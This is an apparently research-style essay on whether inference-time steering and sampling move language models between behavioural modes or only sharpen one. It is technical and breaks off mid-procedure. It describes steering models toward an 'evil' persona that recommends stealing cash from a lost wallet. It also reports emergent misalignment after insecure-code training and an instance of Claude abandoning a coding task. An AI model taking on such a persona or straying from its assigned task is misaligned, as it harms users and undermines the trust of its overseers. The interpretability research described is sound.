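# Can inference-time steering move a language model between behavioural modes, or only sharpen the current one?

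## Behavioural modes, and the difference between moving and sharpening

Inference-time steering changes how a language model behaves while it runs, without retraining it. The same model can behave in several distinct ways, or modes. It can answer as a helpful assistant or speak as a villain in a story, and it can work through a problem step by step or answer immediately. Researchers have not settled whether steering can move a model from one mode to another or can only strengthen the one it is already in.

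In *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026) describe the "evil" persona as a character that harms or manipulates people through deception and cruelty. In their example, a question about a neighbour's lost wallet with a lot of cash inside, the evil reply recommends taking the cash and returning the wallet empty. They steered several versions of OLMo-3-7B, an open language model, by adding an "evil" vector to its internal activations. A second model scored the answers from 0 to 100 for how evil they were, and the scores rose. This could mean that the vector replaced the assistant with another character, who would presumably also lie about unrelated matters, or that it turned up one trait in the same assistant.

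### How a model generates text, and where one can intervene

A language model produces text one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. *Where is the Mind?* (Beckmann and Butlin, 2026) gives a compact account of how this works. The network turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes it through a stack of layers. Each layer uses the vector to compute an update and adds it to the vector, and researchers call this running sum the residual stream. The intermediate numbers are the model's activations. After the last layer, the model converts the vector into a probability for every token in its vocabulary, a sampler draws one, and the process repeats with that token added to the text. The layers also store vectors for every position they have processed. The model can use these at later positions, so earlier parts of a conversation affect the current token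 through the stored vectors as well as through the text. The model's weights, the parameters set during training, stay fixed throughout.

An inference-time intervention changes something in this loop other than the weights. A new prompt would count, but the methods at issue leave the prompt alone:

- Temperature rescales the next-token probabilities before each draw, so that a low setting favours likely tokens and a high one gives more random text.
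- Power sampling raises the probability of each whole output to a power above 1, renormalises, and draws from the result.
- Replica exchange, or parallel tempering, runs several samplers at different sharpness levels and lets them swap states.
- Guidance compares the model's predictions with and without some condition, and extrapolates beyond the conditional one.
- Reward weighting makes an output more probable the higher it scores on a separate reward function.
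- Activation steering adds a vector to the residual stream, usually a direction that researchers found by contrasting examples of two behaviours.

### Output as a mixture

Write x for a complete output to a given prompt. The simplest way to express the idea that a model has several ways of behaving is a mixture:

p(x) = Σₖ wₖ pₖ(x)

Each pₖ is the distribution of outputs that one way of behaving would produce by itself, and wₖ is the probability that the output comes from it. The weights add to 1. Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023) wrote language models in this form in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*. They suggested that the components could be the sources of the training text, since a toxic source and a polite one induce different distributions. They also showed that a prompt changes the weights. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025) extend the idea to steering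 vectors in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*.

A behavioural mode is a distinct and self-consistent way of behaving, modelled as one component of the mixture, with mode weight wₖ. Other papers use such terms more loosely. Moskvoretskii and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has yet defined "persona" precisely, and *Your LLM, Your Style* (Liu, Liu et al., 2026) uses "behavioral mode" for any concrete way of acting in a situation, such as sorting things into fixed categories before starting a task.

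A behavioural mode can also be a response strategy rather than a persona. Jalal-Kamali (2026), in *From Behavior to Mechanism*, pressed six leading models to reveal their reasoning, using the same requests for each. GPT-5 gave the answer but withheld the reasoning on 99 of 100 items, while the other five models did so on none of 500.

Steering can change a mixture of modes in two ways. Moving, or relocation, changes the modes' weights enough that a different mode dominates the output. Sharpening concentrates probability on outputs that are already likely. Within a mode, this makes the behaviour more typical or more intense.

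An invented example shows both. Suppose a model answers the wallet question as an assistant with weight 0.95 and as an evil persona with weight 0.05. The assistant recommends returning the wallet untouched 70% of the time and asking for a reward 30% of the time. The evil persona recommends taking the cash 80% of the time and keeping everything 20% of the time.

| Answer | Original | Sharpened | Trait turned up | Moved |
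|---|---|---|---|---|
| Return it untouched (assistant) | 66.5% | 84.2% | 9.5% | 7% |
| Return it, ask for a reward (assistant) | 28.5% | 15.5% | 85.5% | 3% |
| Take the cash, return the wallet (evil) | 4% | 0.3% | 4% | 72% |
| Keep everything (evil) | 1% | 0.02% | 1% | 18% |
| Total weight of the evil persona | 5% | 0.3% | 5% | 90% |

The sharpened column shows every probability after squaring and renormalising. Each persona gives its most likely answer more often, and the evil persona nearly vanishes, because squaring shrinks small probabilities by the largest factor.

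In the next column, the assistant is greedier and asks for a reward in 90% of its answers. A user would notice the greed, but no new character has appeared. The change belongs with sharpening rather than moving, because it reshapes one component and leaves the weights at 0.95 and 0.05. It is not sharpening in the strict sense, since it favours an answer that used to be less common.

Moving changes the odds between the personas, which start at 19 to 1 against the evil one. Multiplying the probability of every evil answer by 19 and renormalising makes the two personas equally likely. This shifts the log-odds, the natural logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities, by 2.9 nats. A factor of 171, or 5.1 nats, gives the evil persona 90% of the output. Multiplying each output's probability by a factor that favours some property is called a tilt. The tilt here leaves the relative probabilities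 of answers within each persona unchanged.

The two operations can overlap. Sharpening favours modes with few responses as well as modes with high total probability. If the assistant spread its 95% evenly over a thousand phrasings while the evil persona always gave one fixed reply, squaring the probabilities and renormalising would raise the evil persona's share of the output from 5% to 73%. The effect of steering can also change with its strength. In the simplest method that *MidSteer* (2026) analyses, steering subtracts β times the activation's component along a concept direction. At β = 1, this removes the concept. At β = 2, it reverses the component's sign, which switches the activation to the other concept. Beyond 2, the new concept is stronger than the old one was.

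### Separate characters or sliding traits

The formula alone does not show that a model has modes, because one can write any distribution as a mixture in endless ways. For example, one could group answers by their first letter and call the groups components. Wolf and colleagues therefore state their main results only for components that differ enough from one another. To claim that a model has modes, one needs some reason to think that the components correspond to something real.

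According to *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026), published by the AI company Anthropic, a language model learns in pretraining to predict text by and about an enormous range of people and fictional characters, which requires some model of their goals and habits. Post-training, the later stage that turns the predictor into a product, then elicits and refines one of these characters, the Assistant. Beckmann and Butlin interpret this as shifting weight toward the Assistant while leaving the other characters in place. In *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation*, Kang, Wright and colleagues (2026) similarly treat models from before post-training as "Persona Mixture Models" that simulate people more accurately than assistants told to play a role. On this view, an evil persona is still in the model at low weight, and steering could in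 principle raise that weight.

Marks and colleagues' best evidence for this view is probably emergent misalignment. When developers train a model to write insecure code, it also expresses a wish to harm people, although nothing in the code examples teaches that. Someone who plants security holes is more likely than average to be malicious, so training that favours planting them brings in a character who is also malicious. Marks and colleagues also cite internal features for sycophancy, secrecy and sarcasm. These features are active on text about humans with those traits, and they produce the same behaviour in the Assistant when researchers inject them.

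They say they are unsure how complete the account is. It also leaves open whether the characters are separate from one another, which matters for steering, because a model may hold a distribution over characters with no empty space between them.

The rival picture treats traits as matters of degree. Frising and Balcells (2025), in *Linear Personality Probing and Steering in LLMs*, argue that classing traits as either present or absent is too coarse for personality. They had Llama 3.3 70B fill in a personality questionnaire as each of 406 fictional characters, and fitted directions in its activations to the resulting scores on five continuous traits. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) maps 240 traits as directions in one space. Steering results often look graded too. In *PERSONA* (2026), average scores for inventiveness rose from about 40 to about 95 as steering strength went from −1 to +2. If this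 picture is right, "evil" lies far along a continuous axis, with no boundary separating it from other behaviour.

In *R²A*, Zhang, You and colleagues (2026) show that the mixture formula still holds when the persona state is continuous, with an integral replacing the sum. They separate selecting a state, which corresponds to the mixture weights, from realizing it as text, which corresponds to the components. In their framework, a persona prompt acts only through selection. Because selection can now shift by any small amount, "another mode" no longer has a sharp meaning.

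Beckmann and Butlin make the disagreement testable by asking whether the space of personas contains basins of attraction, regions from which the model ends up in the same behaviour. A basin should be privileged, meaning the model tends to converge on it, and sticky, meaning the model is hard to move out of it. They find partial evidence for at least three: the assistant, the evil persona, and a persona that claims to be conscious. Graded axes and basins can coexist, just as a landscape has both continuous coordinates and valleys, so smooth steering curves do not rule out modes.

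### Four tests

Four questions help distinguish moving a model to another mode from strengthening a trait in its current one. At intermediate steering strength, do outputs fall into two groups, or do they all shift gradually? Do many untargeted behaviours change together? Does the text stay coherent? Does the change last after the steering stops? Each test can mislead, but for different reasons, so passing several is much stronger evidence of a move than passing one.

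If steering moves a model between modes, an intermediate steering strength should produce some answers from the old persona and some from the new, with few in between. Checking this requires scores for individual answers, but published work mostly reports averages. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026) classifies traits as steerable by their mean scores, and *LLM Persona Unlearning* (2026) defines persona expression as an expected value. An average of 50 can come from answers that all score 50 or from equal numbers of 0s and 100s. *PERSONA* reports a smooth rise in trait scores, but this is weaker evidence that individual answers change gradually than it seems, because a gradual increase in the share of answers from the new persona would produce the same curve.

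In one comparison on the base model, Moskvoretskii and colleagues found that evil steering raised scores by 11.2 points on average, with a standard deviation of 26.5. That spread rules out an equal increase for every answer. It is consistent with a large increase for a minority of answers. If 15% of answers rose by 74 points and the rest did not change, the mean would be 11.1 and the standard deviation 26.4. Other distributions would fit as well.

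Outputs can also fall into two groups when the model doesn't have two modes. Frising and Balcells asked the model to pick the five statements that suited it best from ten about extraversion, and its choices changed in steps as the steering grew because the format forced them to. Jalal-Kamali's finding that injecting one direction into Llama 3.3 70B raised a behaviour from 0% to 86% is open to a similar doubt, because the judges had to choose among fixed labels. Conversely, two modes can look like one. *Thermodynamic and Statistical Signatures of Modality Changes in Concentration Distributions* (2026) models a system that flips at random between two states. The distribution has two peaks when the flipping is slow, but they merge into one in the middle when it is fast. Texts that alternated between personas from sentence to sentence could likewise produce a single peak if each text received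 only one score.

The persona selection model predicts that traits change together, so a natural test is whether steering one trait also changes others. But an imprecise vector also has broad effects. In *Stories in Space* (2026), steering for sadness also shifted anger, which could happen without a new character. Liu and colleagues found that vectors built from a model's final responses tended to add dismissiveness and low engagement to the intended style. They also found that an unsteered model's behavioural profile changes with the setting. Across first-person choices, advice and task work, profiles of the same model correlated at 0.76 on average and 0.37 in the worst case. Some untargeted behaviours will therefore differ between two measurements even without steering, so a claim that steering has broad effects needs to account for this baseline variation.

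Checking for coherence is mostly useful for ruling results out. Frising and Balcells got gibberish once the steering strength passed 0.4, which doesn't count as a persona. Liu and colleagues noticed that steering in some early layers seemed to have a large effect only because one end of the range produced collapsed or unreadable answers, so they counted a result only where such answers stayed below 1%. Coherent text doesn't show that the model has moved to another mode, because an assistant with one trait turned up also writes coherently. The model may also have moved even if its text is incoherent, since the steering may have been stronger than the move required.

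Persistence is the criterion closest to the meaning of "basin". A model that has entered another basin should stay there for a while after the operator removes the vector, whereas a trait that was only held in place by the vector should revert. But a model's output depends on everything it has already written, so a few steered paragraphs make similar text more likely whether or not the model has changed basins. The stored activations from those paragraphs also retain effects of the steering. Beckmann and Butlin tested the influence of stored activations on Qwen 3 32B, after a conversation that had led it to describe itself as a "ghost in the machine" ten times out of ten. They left the transcript unchanged and shifted the stored activations of its past replies by about 15% along the assistant direction. It then called itself a language model ten times out of ten. A lasting change may therefore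 depend on a record of past steering that continues to affect the model's output. A change that fades is also ambiguous, because an intervention can alter the mode weights while it is on and have no effect on the next conversation.

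## Metastability and how generated text commits to a mode

Beckmann and Butlin's sticky basins resemble what physicists call metastability. A metastable system stays in one region far longer than it needs to explore it, and only rarely crosses to another. If a language model's modes are like this, steering has to carry the model over a barrier, and success depends on the barrier's height. The comparison is only about half right, because the barrier is absent when a model starts a new text and builds up as the text grows.

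### A particle in two wells

Picture a particle in a landscape with two valleys, or wells, and a ridge between them. Random kicks keep jostling the particle, and the temperature sets their strength. It settles near the bottom of its own well quickly. To reach the other well it needs an unusual run of kicks that nearly all push uphill, and the higher the ridge, the rarer such a run is. Hendrik Kramers worked out the average wait in 1940:

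waiting time ≈ C × exp(barrier / temperature)

The barrier is the height of the ridge above the bottom of the well. C depends on friction and on how sharply the landscape curves at the bottom and at the top. The Eyring–Kramers formula extends this to landscapes with many dimensions. Freidlin–Wentzell theory also covers systems that have no landscape, only a direction of drift at each point. There, the barrier measures the minimum push against the drift that random kicks must supply for the system to escape. Farid (2026), in *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems*, checked Kramers' law by simulating 400 particles at each of several noise levels. The barrier estimated from the waiting times was 0.23, compared with a true value of 0.25.

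Because the barrier sits in an exponent, moderate changes have large effects. Take two equally deep wells with a barrier of 10, a temperature of 1, and C = 1 for simplicity. The average wait is about 22,000 time units. Doubling the temperature cuts it to about 148. So does tilting the landscape until the barrier out of the left well is only 5. The difference shows on the way back, because a tilt that lowers the left well's barrier by 5 raises the right well's barrier by about as much:

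| | Wait, left to right | Wait, right to left | Time spent in right well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 22,000 | 22,000 | 50% |
| Temperature doubled | 148 | 148 | 50% |
| Landscape tilted | 148 | 3.3 million | 99.995% |

A hotter particle crosses more often in both directions but still spends half its time on each side. Heat makes every barrier easier to cross, including any that keep the particle out of unwanted regions. Tilting the landscape makes the particle spend more time in one well. This is the same operation as the tilt in the wallet example. At equilibrium, a state's probability is proportional to exp(−energy / temperature), so adding a slope to the energy multiplies each state's probability by a factor that grows towards one side.

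### Fresh samples have no barrier to cross

The particle starts in one well and can only reach the other through the points in between. A language model that starts afresh from the prompt doesn't have to pass through intermediate states. Each run samples a mode according to the weights, so an evil persona with a weight of 5% appears in one run out of 20 on average, however different it is from the assistant and however implausible a text halfway between the two would be.

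Something like a barrier appears once the model has begun to write. Each token it writes in one mode is evidence that the text belongs to that mode, and the model predicts the next token from everything written so far. By Bayes' rule, the log-odds of a target mode against the current one are

log-odds after n tokens = starting log-odds + Σᵢ log [ p_target(xᵢ | earlier tokens) / p_current(xᵢ | earlier tokens) ]

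where xᵢ is the i-th token. When the current mode is doing the writing, the terms in the sum are negative on average.

Suppose the target mode starts with log-odds of −4, a probability of 1.8%, and each token adds 0.5 nats of evidence against it. At the start, an intervention that shifts the log-odds by 6 nats raises them to +2, and the target mode then produces 88% of the texts. After four tokens, the same shift only makes the odds even, and after ten it gives the target a 5% chance. After 40 tokens, the log-odds are −24, and the shift raises the target's chance to only about one in 66 million.

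Unlike the particle, whose chance of escape doesn't depend on how long it has sat in its well, the model becomes less likely to switch modes with every token. The timing of an intervention therefore matters as much as its strength. Its duration matters as much too, because continued steering can change which tokens the model writes, and therefore the evidence they provide for each mode. If continued steering changed that evidence from −0.5 to +0.1 nats per token, the log-odds would rise from −24 to 0, or even odds, after 240 more tokens.

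The example probably overstates the lock-in, and its log-odds of −24 are closer to a worst case than to a forecast. It assumes that one mode produces the whole text, but real documents contain quoted speech, plot twists and changes of mind, and a model trained on them should assign some probability to such changes. If the model assigns a one-in-a-thousand chance to a change of writer at each token, the log-odds in the example stop falling at about −6.5. A shift of 6 nats then gives the target a 38% chance, however long the text is.

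### Critical windows

The example also spreads the evidence evenly through the text, but in real text it may be uneven. *Blink of an eye* (Li, Karan and Chen, 2025) studies when a text commits to a mode, starting from the same kind of mixture. Its basic experiment takes a finished text from one mode, deletes the last part, and has the model write a new ending. Deleting only a few words almost always gives a text in the original mode, while deleting everything gives a text in each mode with probability equal to that mode's weight in the mixture. A critical window is a short stretch of text over which the outcome changes from the first result to the second.

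Their main theorem concerns a group of modes inside a larger group, such as the correct answers to a question among all answers to it. If the cut removes enough text to hide whether the remainder came from the smaller group, but leaves enough to show that it came from the larger one, the rewritten texts closely follow the larger group's distribution. Li and colleagues measure closeness by total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same event. Suppose that, after the cut, this distance is at most ε between the smaller and larger groups, and at least 1 − ε² between the larger group and everything outside it. The error is then at most ε(1 + max(1, W)/√2), where W is the weight outside the larger group divided by the weight inside it. The theorem assumes nothing about the shape of the modes, but it doesn't guarantee that a suitable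 cut exists, and for some mixtures none does.

One of the paper's worked cases is close to the log-odds example. At each step, a solver moves one step towards the answer or one step away from it. It moves forward with probability 0.5 + Δ in a strong mode and 0.5 − Δ in a weak mode. The critical window is on the order of 1/Δ² steps wide, regardless of the solution's length. Half a nat of evidence per step corresponds to a Δ of about 0.24, so the strong solver moves forward 74% of the time and the weak one 26%. At that Δ, the text commits to a mode within tens of steps, even if the solution is thousands of steps long.

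In other cases, the evidence of the mode appears all at once. During a demonstration, Anthropic's model Claude broke off a coding task to look at pictures of Yellowstone. Li and colleagues model this as two modes that write identical text until the switch. Because the earlier text doesn't favour either mode, an intervention just before the switch would have to overcome only the starting odds.

They first tested the theory on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model, with a prompt that had five blanks to fill. For one blank, the model chose whether a pirate or a ninja jumped across the ship. Over 10,000 generations, the probability of getting the original answers back rose sharply at exactly the tokens that revealed each choice. One text can thus contain a series of windows, each narrowing the options further. On this account, a text's persona could be set in its opening words and its strategy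 some paragraphs later.

In the harder test, which used reasoning, three models with seven or eight billion parameters answered 400 questions from each of seven benchmarks. The researchers cut each answer at a series of points and resampled the rest 100 times from each point. They counted a critical window wherever the probability of reaching the same final answer rose by more than 0.5 between neighbouring cuts. On the mathematics benchmark MATH, windows appeared in 42.2% of Llama's answers, 30.2% of Phi-3's and 16.6% of Qwen-2.5's. Answers with a window were less accurate than those without, by 36 to 46 percentage points on MATH.

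Part of that link probably comes from the definition. If a model gives the same answer 80% of the time from the question alone, the probability of that answer has little room to jump, and such questions tend to be easy for the model. The percentages therefore reflect both how suddenly the text commits and how uncertain the model was at the start. Most answers had no window, so sudden commitment to a final answer is common but not typical.

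### Hallucination as commitment

Resampling shows when a text has committed to a mode, but not how hard that commitment is to undo from inside the model. Akarlar (2026), in *Hallucination as Trajectory Commitment*, tried to measure this difficulty on Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open model. The two modes were correct answers and hallucinations, meaning fluent but false answers. The model completed each of 61 prompts 20 times, and on 27 of them it produced at least two completions of each kind. Asked for the capital of Myanmar, it gave the right answer, Naypyidaw, 3 times and a wrong one, such as Yangon, 17 times. The model's predictions in correct and hallucinated runs usually diverged right after the first generated token.

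For the main experiment, Akarlar took a run of one kind, replaced its activation at one layer with the activation from a run of the other kind on the same prompt, and let the model continue. The replacement came just after the first token, which stayed in the text. Each of the 28 layers got 24 trials in each direction:

| Direction | Best layer | Average over layers |
|---|---|---|
| Correct run turns into a hallucination | 87.5% | 68.5% |
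| Hallucinated run turns correct | 33.3% | 16.0% |

Akarlar concludes that hallucination is a deep basin, easy to enter and hard to leave. The evidence is weaker than the table suggests. With only 24 trials per layer, the best of 28 layers will look good partly by luck. The same replacement at layer 20 corrected 12.5%, 20.8% and 29.2% of runs in three different parts of the study. Extending the replacement from one token to four raised the correction rate from 12.5% to 33.3%. This fits the idea that escape takes sustained intervention, but the increase is only from 3 successes to 8.

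The baseline is a bigger problem. When the model answered these prompts again, it was correct only 10.4% of the time. A replacement that carried no useful information and only knocked the run off course would in effect make the model choose again, turning most correct runs into failures and few hallucinated runs into correct ones. That would look like an asymmetry between basins, even though the only cause would be that correct answers are unlikely. Inserting unrelated activations into correct runs would help to separate the explanations, but the study's controls cover only the opposite direction. Some of the asymmetry may well be real, but the data don't show how much.

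The study does support the claim that matching activations carry some information about the right answer. At the best layer, they corrected 33.3% of runs, compared with 12.5% for activations from a correct run on a different prompt, though the difference falls just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance.

Akarlar found a direction in the activations that distinguished hallucinated runs from correct ones with about 80% accuracy. In a preliminary test, removing this direction while the model wrote did not prevent hallucination, and the signal returned within two or three steps. The direction may only correlate with hallucination, but removing a direction that causes it would also fail if the text already written kept restoring the signal.

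### Repetition loops: a barrier that grows and then stops

Text creating its own barrier to leaving a mode has been measured directly only in a much cruder behaviour, the loops in which language models sometimes get stuck repeating a phrase or sentence. Farid had two small, old models, GPT-2 and Pythia-160M, each continue 40 prompts by always choosing the most likely token. For each model, 37 of the 40 texts ended in a loop.

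To leave a loop, a sampler has to pick a token other than the one that continues it. The chance of this depends on the logits, the scores that the model converts into probabilities. If an alternative's logit is lower than the continuing token's by some gap, the alternative is exp(−gap / temperature) times as likely to be picked. This is the exponential from Kramers' law, with the gap as the barrier, and it follows directly from how the model computes probabilities.

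In GPT-2, the median smallest gap was 0.36 in the second repetition, 2.33 in the sixth and 3.63 in the twentieth. At temperature 1, this means the most likely exit from the loop went from 70% as likely as the loop's own token to under 3% as likely. The gap then stops growing, at a median of 4.2 in GPT-2 and 3.6 in Pythia-160M. This matches the version of the log-odds example in which the writer may change, where escape becomes difficult but only up to a limit. Across the Pythia models, that limit rose from 3.0 at 70 million parameters to 4.8 at one billion.

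Farid then tried to break the loops in GPT-2. From a starting temperature of 0.3, raising the temperature whenever a loop appeared cut the share of looping texts from 68% to 6%, but 94% of the texts were still repetitive. Resampling from the first token of the loop at temperature 0.5 removed every exact loop, but 91% of the texts stayed repetitive. Farid argues that these methods change the noise while "the trap is stored in the context". The next step would be to try editing the stored activations or adding a steering vector.

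Loops are a degenerate case, and a persona is much less rigid than a repeated sentence. Farid lists the metastability of coherent text as a conjecture. Still, the loops show that text can accumulate so much evidence for its current mode that an intervention that would have worked earlier fails, and that this accumulation can level off.

### Where barriers fit better

The barrier picture fits reasoning steps more naturally than tokens, because a line of reasoning can return to an earlier point. *Metastable Dynamics of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Kim, Wu et al., 2025) describes reasoning as a walk between assertions. Easy steps, such as rearranging an equation, connect assertions within a cluster. Hard steps, such as applying the right theorem, lead from one cluster to another and have a small probability, proportional to ε.

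They define metastability by choosing one representative assertion in each cluster and comparing two probabilities. The first is the probability that the walk, starting from a representative, reaches a different one before it returns. The second is the probability that the walk, starting from any other assertion, reaches some representative before it returns. The set of representatives is metastable if the ratio of the first probability to the second goes to zero as ε does. This means the walk finds the centre of its local cluster far more easily than it gets to the next cluster.

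With K clusters of about M assertions each, reaching the goal takes on the order of KM/ε steps, ignoring logarithmic factors. The walk spends about 1/M of its time at assertions that have a way out, leaves the cluster from them with a probability of order ε, and has to leave about K clusters. A barrier of 10 at temperature 1 corresponds to an ε of about 1/22,000. With ten clusters of 100 assertions each, reaching the goal would then take about 22 million steps.

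Raising ε shortens the search in proportion, but making all unlikely steps likelier doesn't, because clusters contain many unlikely steps that lead nowhere new. Kim and colleagues instead run several walks in parallel from one assertion until they have mapped its cluster. They let each walk continue until it leaves, record the step by which it left, and make those steps likelier. The average distribution of next steps hardly changes, yet the walk reaches new clusters much sooner. A small intervention can therefore move a model between clusters if it acts on the right steps. These are difficult to identify because, locally, a step into a new cluster looks like any other rare step. For a related task that adds a logical puzzle, Kim and colleagues prove that a gradient-based learner restricted to the neighbourhood of one reasoning path cannot succeed with a polynomial number of queries.

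All of this is theory rather than evidence from a trained language model. It also assumes that the next assertion depends only on the current one, so the chance of leaving a cluster doesn't fall as the walk spends longer there. In a real model, the next assertion depends on the whole chain of reasoning, including failed attempts, so the theory may understate how stuck the model can get.

Masked language models are the closest analogue of the particle. A model such as BERT fills in blanks, so it can revise any word in a text, including earlier ones. In *Mixing Times of Glauber Dynamics on Masked Language Models*, Sana, Wolf and colleagues (2026) repeatedly picked a random position in a text, hid the token there and had the model draw a new one. They ran 30 such chains on BERT for 10,000 updates each, at temperature 1, and found 17 traps, stretches in which the meaning of the text barely changed.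 The traps lasted 671 updates on average. In the longest, which lasted 4,950, the text consisted only of full stops. In another, which lasted 650, it was a sentence about a theme song for *Jesus Christ Superstar*.

In 4 of the 17 traps, every token was BERT's first choice given all the others. In the other 13, at least one token was not, but the rest of the text still kept it in place. One of these said that winners got two points "while" losers got one, although BERT ranked another word above "while". If modes work like this, changing one word characteristic of a mode won't end the mode, because the surrounding words will tend to bring the original word back.

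The chains did change subject without any steering. Sana and colleagues started 50 of them from passages on five topics and used a separate classifier to score the results by topic. For texts that began with food, the average food score fell from 0.83 to 0.04. Of the 50 chains, 46 passed through politics at some point, mostly without staying there. In another test, on the related model RoBERTa, they started two chains from different passages and coordinated their random draws as closely as possible. The chains soon became identical at temperatures above roughly 1.5 to 2, but at lower temperatures they often still differed after 10,000 updates.

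The theory has the right form here but little predictive power. Sana and colleagues prove that the chance of leaving a suitable trap in one update is at most V × exp(−margin / temperature), where V is the number of tokens in the vocabulary and the margin is how far the model prefers the current tokens to any that would lead out. For the trap of full stops, this gives a lower bound of 0.014 updates on the time to forget the starting text, which is too low to be useful when the trap lasted 4,950. BERT also has no true landscape, because its predictions do not fit together into a single distribution over texts. Changing two words in one order can imply different odds for the final text than changing them in the other order. For GPT-2, which writes from left to right, both orders imply exactly the same odds.

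Sampling from an ordinary language model by revising finished drafts can also run into barriers, which replica exchange is designed to overcome. Replica exchange is unnecessary when each draft starts from scratch.

### Clusters across layers

Other research uses "metastable" to describe what happens inside the network while it processes a text. *Dynamic metastability in the self-attention model* (Geshkovski, Koubbi and colleagues, 2024) treats each token's vector as a point on a sphere and the layers as time. Attention, the part of a layer that mixes information between tokens, pulls each point towards the points most like it. If the points start in well-separated groups, each group contracts quickly, then the groups stay apart for a time that grows exponentially with the sharpness of the attention. In a simulation with five points on a circle, two clusters had formed by time 9 and lasted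 until about time 356.

Similar clusters appear when tokens can attend only to earlier ones, as in models that generate text. In *Clustering in Causal Attention Masking* (2024), 200 points gathered by time 150 into seven clusters that had barely moved by time 500. *Two-Clustering Regime of Token Dynamics in Causal Attention* (2026) covers the case where the attention pattern changes over time.

These are clusters of token vectors in a single pass through the network. The process involves no sampling, and the clusters are not behavioural modes. The "temperature" here describes how selective the attention is and is unrelated to sampling temperature. An exponentially long wait in this setting is therefore not evidence for or against barriers between personas.

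The models are also very simple. *Emergence of meta-stable clustering in mean-field transformer models* (2024) leaves out a main component of each layer and replaces the learned attention matrices with identity matrices, assumptions it describes as "far from realistic". Farid measured how closely GPT-2's token vectors point in the same direction, on a scale from 0 to 1. With random weights, the alignment rose from 0.19 to 0.80 over the twelve layers, as the simple models predict. In the trained GPT-2, it began at 0.81 and stayed between 0.76 and 0.87.

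## Temperature and power sampling

Temperature and power sampling use no information about the behaviour a user wants. They make likely text more likely, and the user controls only how strongly. Sharpening also favours modes with few responses, so these methods can still move a model into another mode, but the user can't choose which one.

### Sharpening tokens and sharpening texts

Sampling at temperature τ raises every next-token probability to the power 1/τ and renormalises before each draw. A temperature of 1 changes nothing, and 0.5 squares the probabilities. Near 0, the model almost always picks the likeliest token, which researchers call greedy decoding. The power distribution applies the same operation to whole outputs:

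π(x) = p(x)^α / Z

Here α is greater than 1, and Z is the sum of p(x)^α over all possible outputs.

The probability of a text is the product of its token probabilities, so one might expect a temperature of 1/α to give the power distribution. It doesn't, because temperature sampling renormalises at every token and the power distribution only once, over complete texts, as *Power-SMC* (2026) explains. Under the power distribution, the probability of the next token is proportional to

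p(token)^α × Σ p(continuation | token)^α

where the sum runs over every way of finishing the text. Temperature sampling uses only p(token)^α. The sum is a look-ahead factor, which is large when a token leads to a few likely continuations and small when it leads to many unlikely ones.

Suppose the first token determines whether an output belongs to mode A or mode B. Mode A has a weight of 0.7, spread evenly over 1,000 outputs, and mode B has a weight of 0.3, spread evenly over 10. For α = 2, the look-ahead factor is 1,000 × (1/1,000)² = 0.001 for A and 10 × (1/10)² = 0.1 for B.

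| | Mode A | Mode B |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 70% | 30% |
| Temperature 0.5 | 84% | 16% |
| Power distribution, α = 2 | 5% | 95% |

Lowering the temperature strengthens the dominant mode, while sampling from the power distribution replaces it. But the temperature result depends on how the modes begin. If A could open with any of ten words, each with a probability of 7%, and B always opened with the same word, halving the temperature would raise B's probability from 30% to 65%.

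*Reasoning with Sampling* (Karan and Du, 2025) treats the look-ahead factor as an advantage for reasoning. A likely token can still lead to many mediocre continuations, and the paper connects such tokens to critical windows. The power distribution strongly disfavours them. At α = 4, it favours a token with one certain completion over a token with 1,000 equally likely completions, unless the second token is initially more than 178 times as likely as the first.

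### What happens to the mode weights

The calculation works for any number of modes, provided that no output belongs to two of them. An output x in mode k then has probability wₖ pₖ(x). Raising this to the power α and adding up all the outputs in the mode gives its new weight, before renormalising:

new wₖ ∝ wₖ^α × Σₓ pₖ(x)^α

The factor wₖ^α favours modes that already had a high weight, and the sum favours modes with little variety. Rényi entropy, H = log(Σₓ pₖ(x)^α) / (1 − α), expresses that variety in nats. For N equally likely outputs it is log N. The log-odds of mode A against mode B after sharpening are

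α log(w_A / w_B) − (α − 1)(H_A − H_B)

*Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation* (Tomihari and Sato, 2026) derives the same entropy term for the choice between two next tokens. In the example, the formula gives 1.7 − 4.6 = −2.9 nats, which corresponds to the 95% probability of B.

Entropy adds up over a text, so small per-token differences between modes can have large effects. For example, an evil persona might have a weight of 5% and an entropy 0.01 nats per token lower than the assistant's. Over 500 tokens the entropies differ by 5 nats, and sampling at α = 4 raises the persona's weight from 5% to 96%. Over 250 tokens, the same α lowers it from 5% to 1.4%. Someone who doesn't know these entropies can't predict whether a given α will raise or lower the persona's weight.

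Tomihari and Sato also prove that, as α rises, the average of any score under the power distribution changes at a rate equal to the covariance between the score and the text's log-probability. If the score is 1 for outputs in a mode and 0 for all others, its average is the mode's weight. That weight changes at a rate equal to its current value times the difference between the average log-probability of the mode's texts and that of all texts. A mode therefore grows as long as its texts are likelier than average. For the same reason, sharpening makes answers more accurate when correct answers tend to be likelier than wrong ones. As a control, Tomihari and Sato applied power sampling to a network with random weights. The log-probability of its text rose, but its accuracy stayed at zero.

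The power distribution tilts p(x) towards text that is already probable under the model, since p(x)^α is p(x) multiplied by p(x)^(α − 1). Tilting towards a property the user chooses requires a separate score or condition.

Statisticians who sample from distributions with several peaks treat these changes in weight as a defect. In *Weight-Preserving Simulated Tempering*, Tawn, Roberts and Rosenthal (2018) note that the weight of each peak can change dramatically with temperature, and they adjust the distribution to keep the weights constant. According to *Modular Markov chain Monte Carlo with application to multimodal sampling* (2026), all widely used tempering methods, including replica exchange, have this problem.

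### Karan and Du's sampler

Nobody can compute Z for a language model, because it is a sum over all possible texts. Karan and Du get around this with the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm, which needs only the ratio between the probabilities of two texts, so that Z cancels. With their main settings, α = 4 and a limit of 3,072 tokens, the procedure is as follows:

1. The model writes a block of 192 tokens at temperature 0.25.
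2. The sampler picks a random position in the text so far. The model keeps everything before that position and rewrites the rest, up to the end of the block, again at temperature 0.25.
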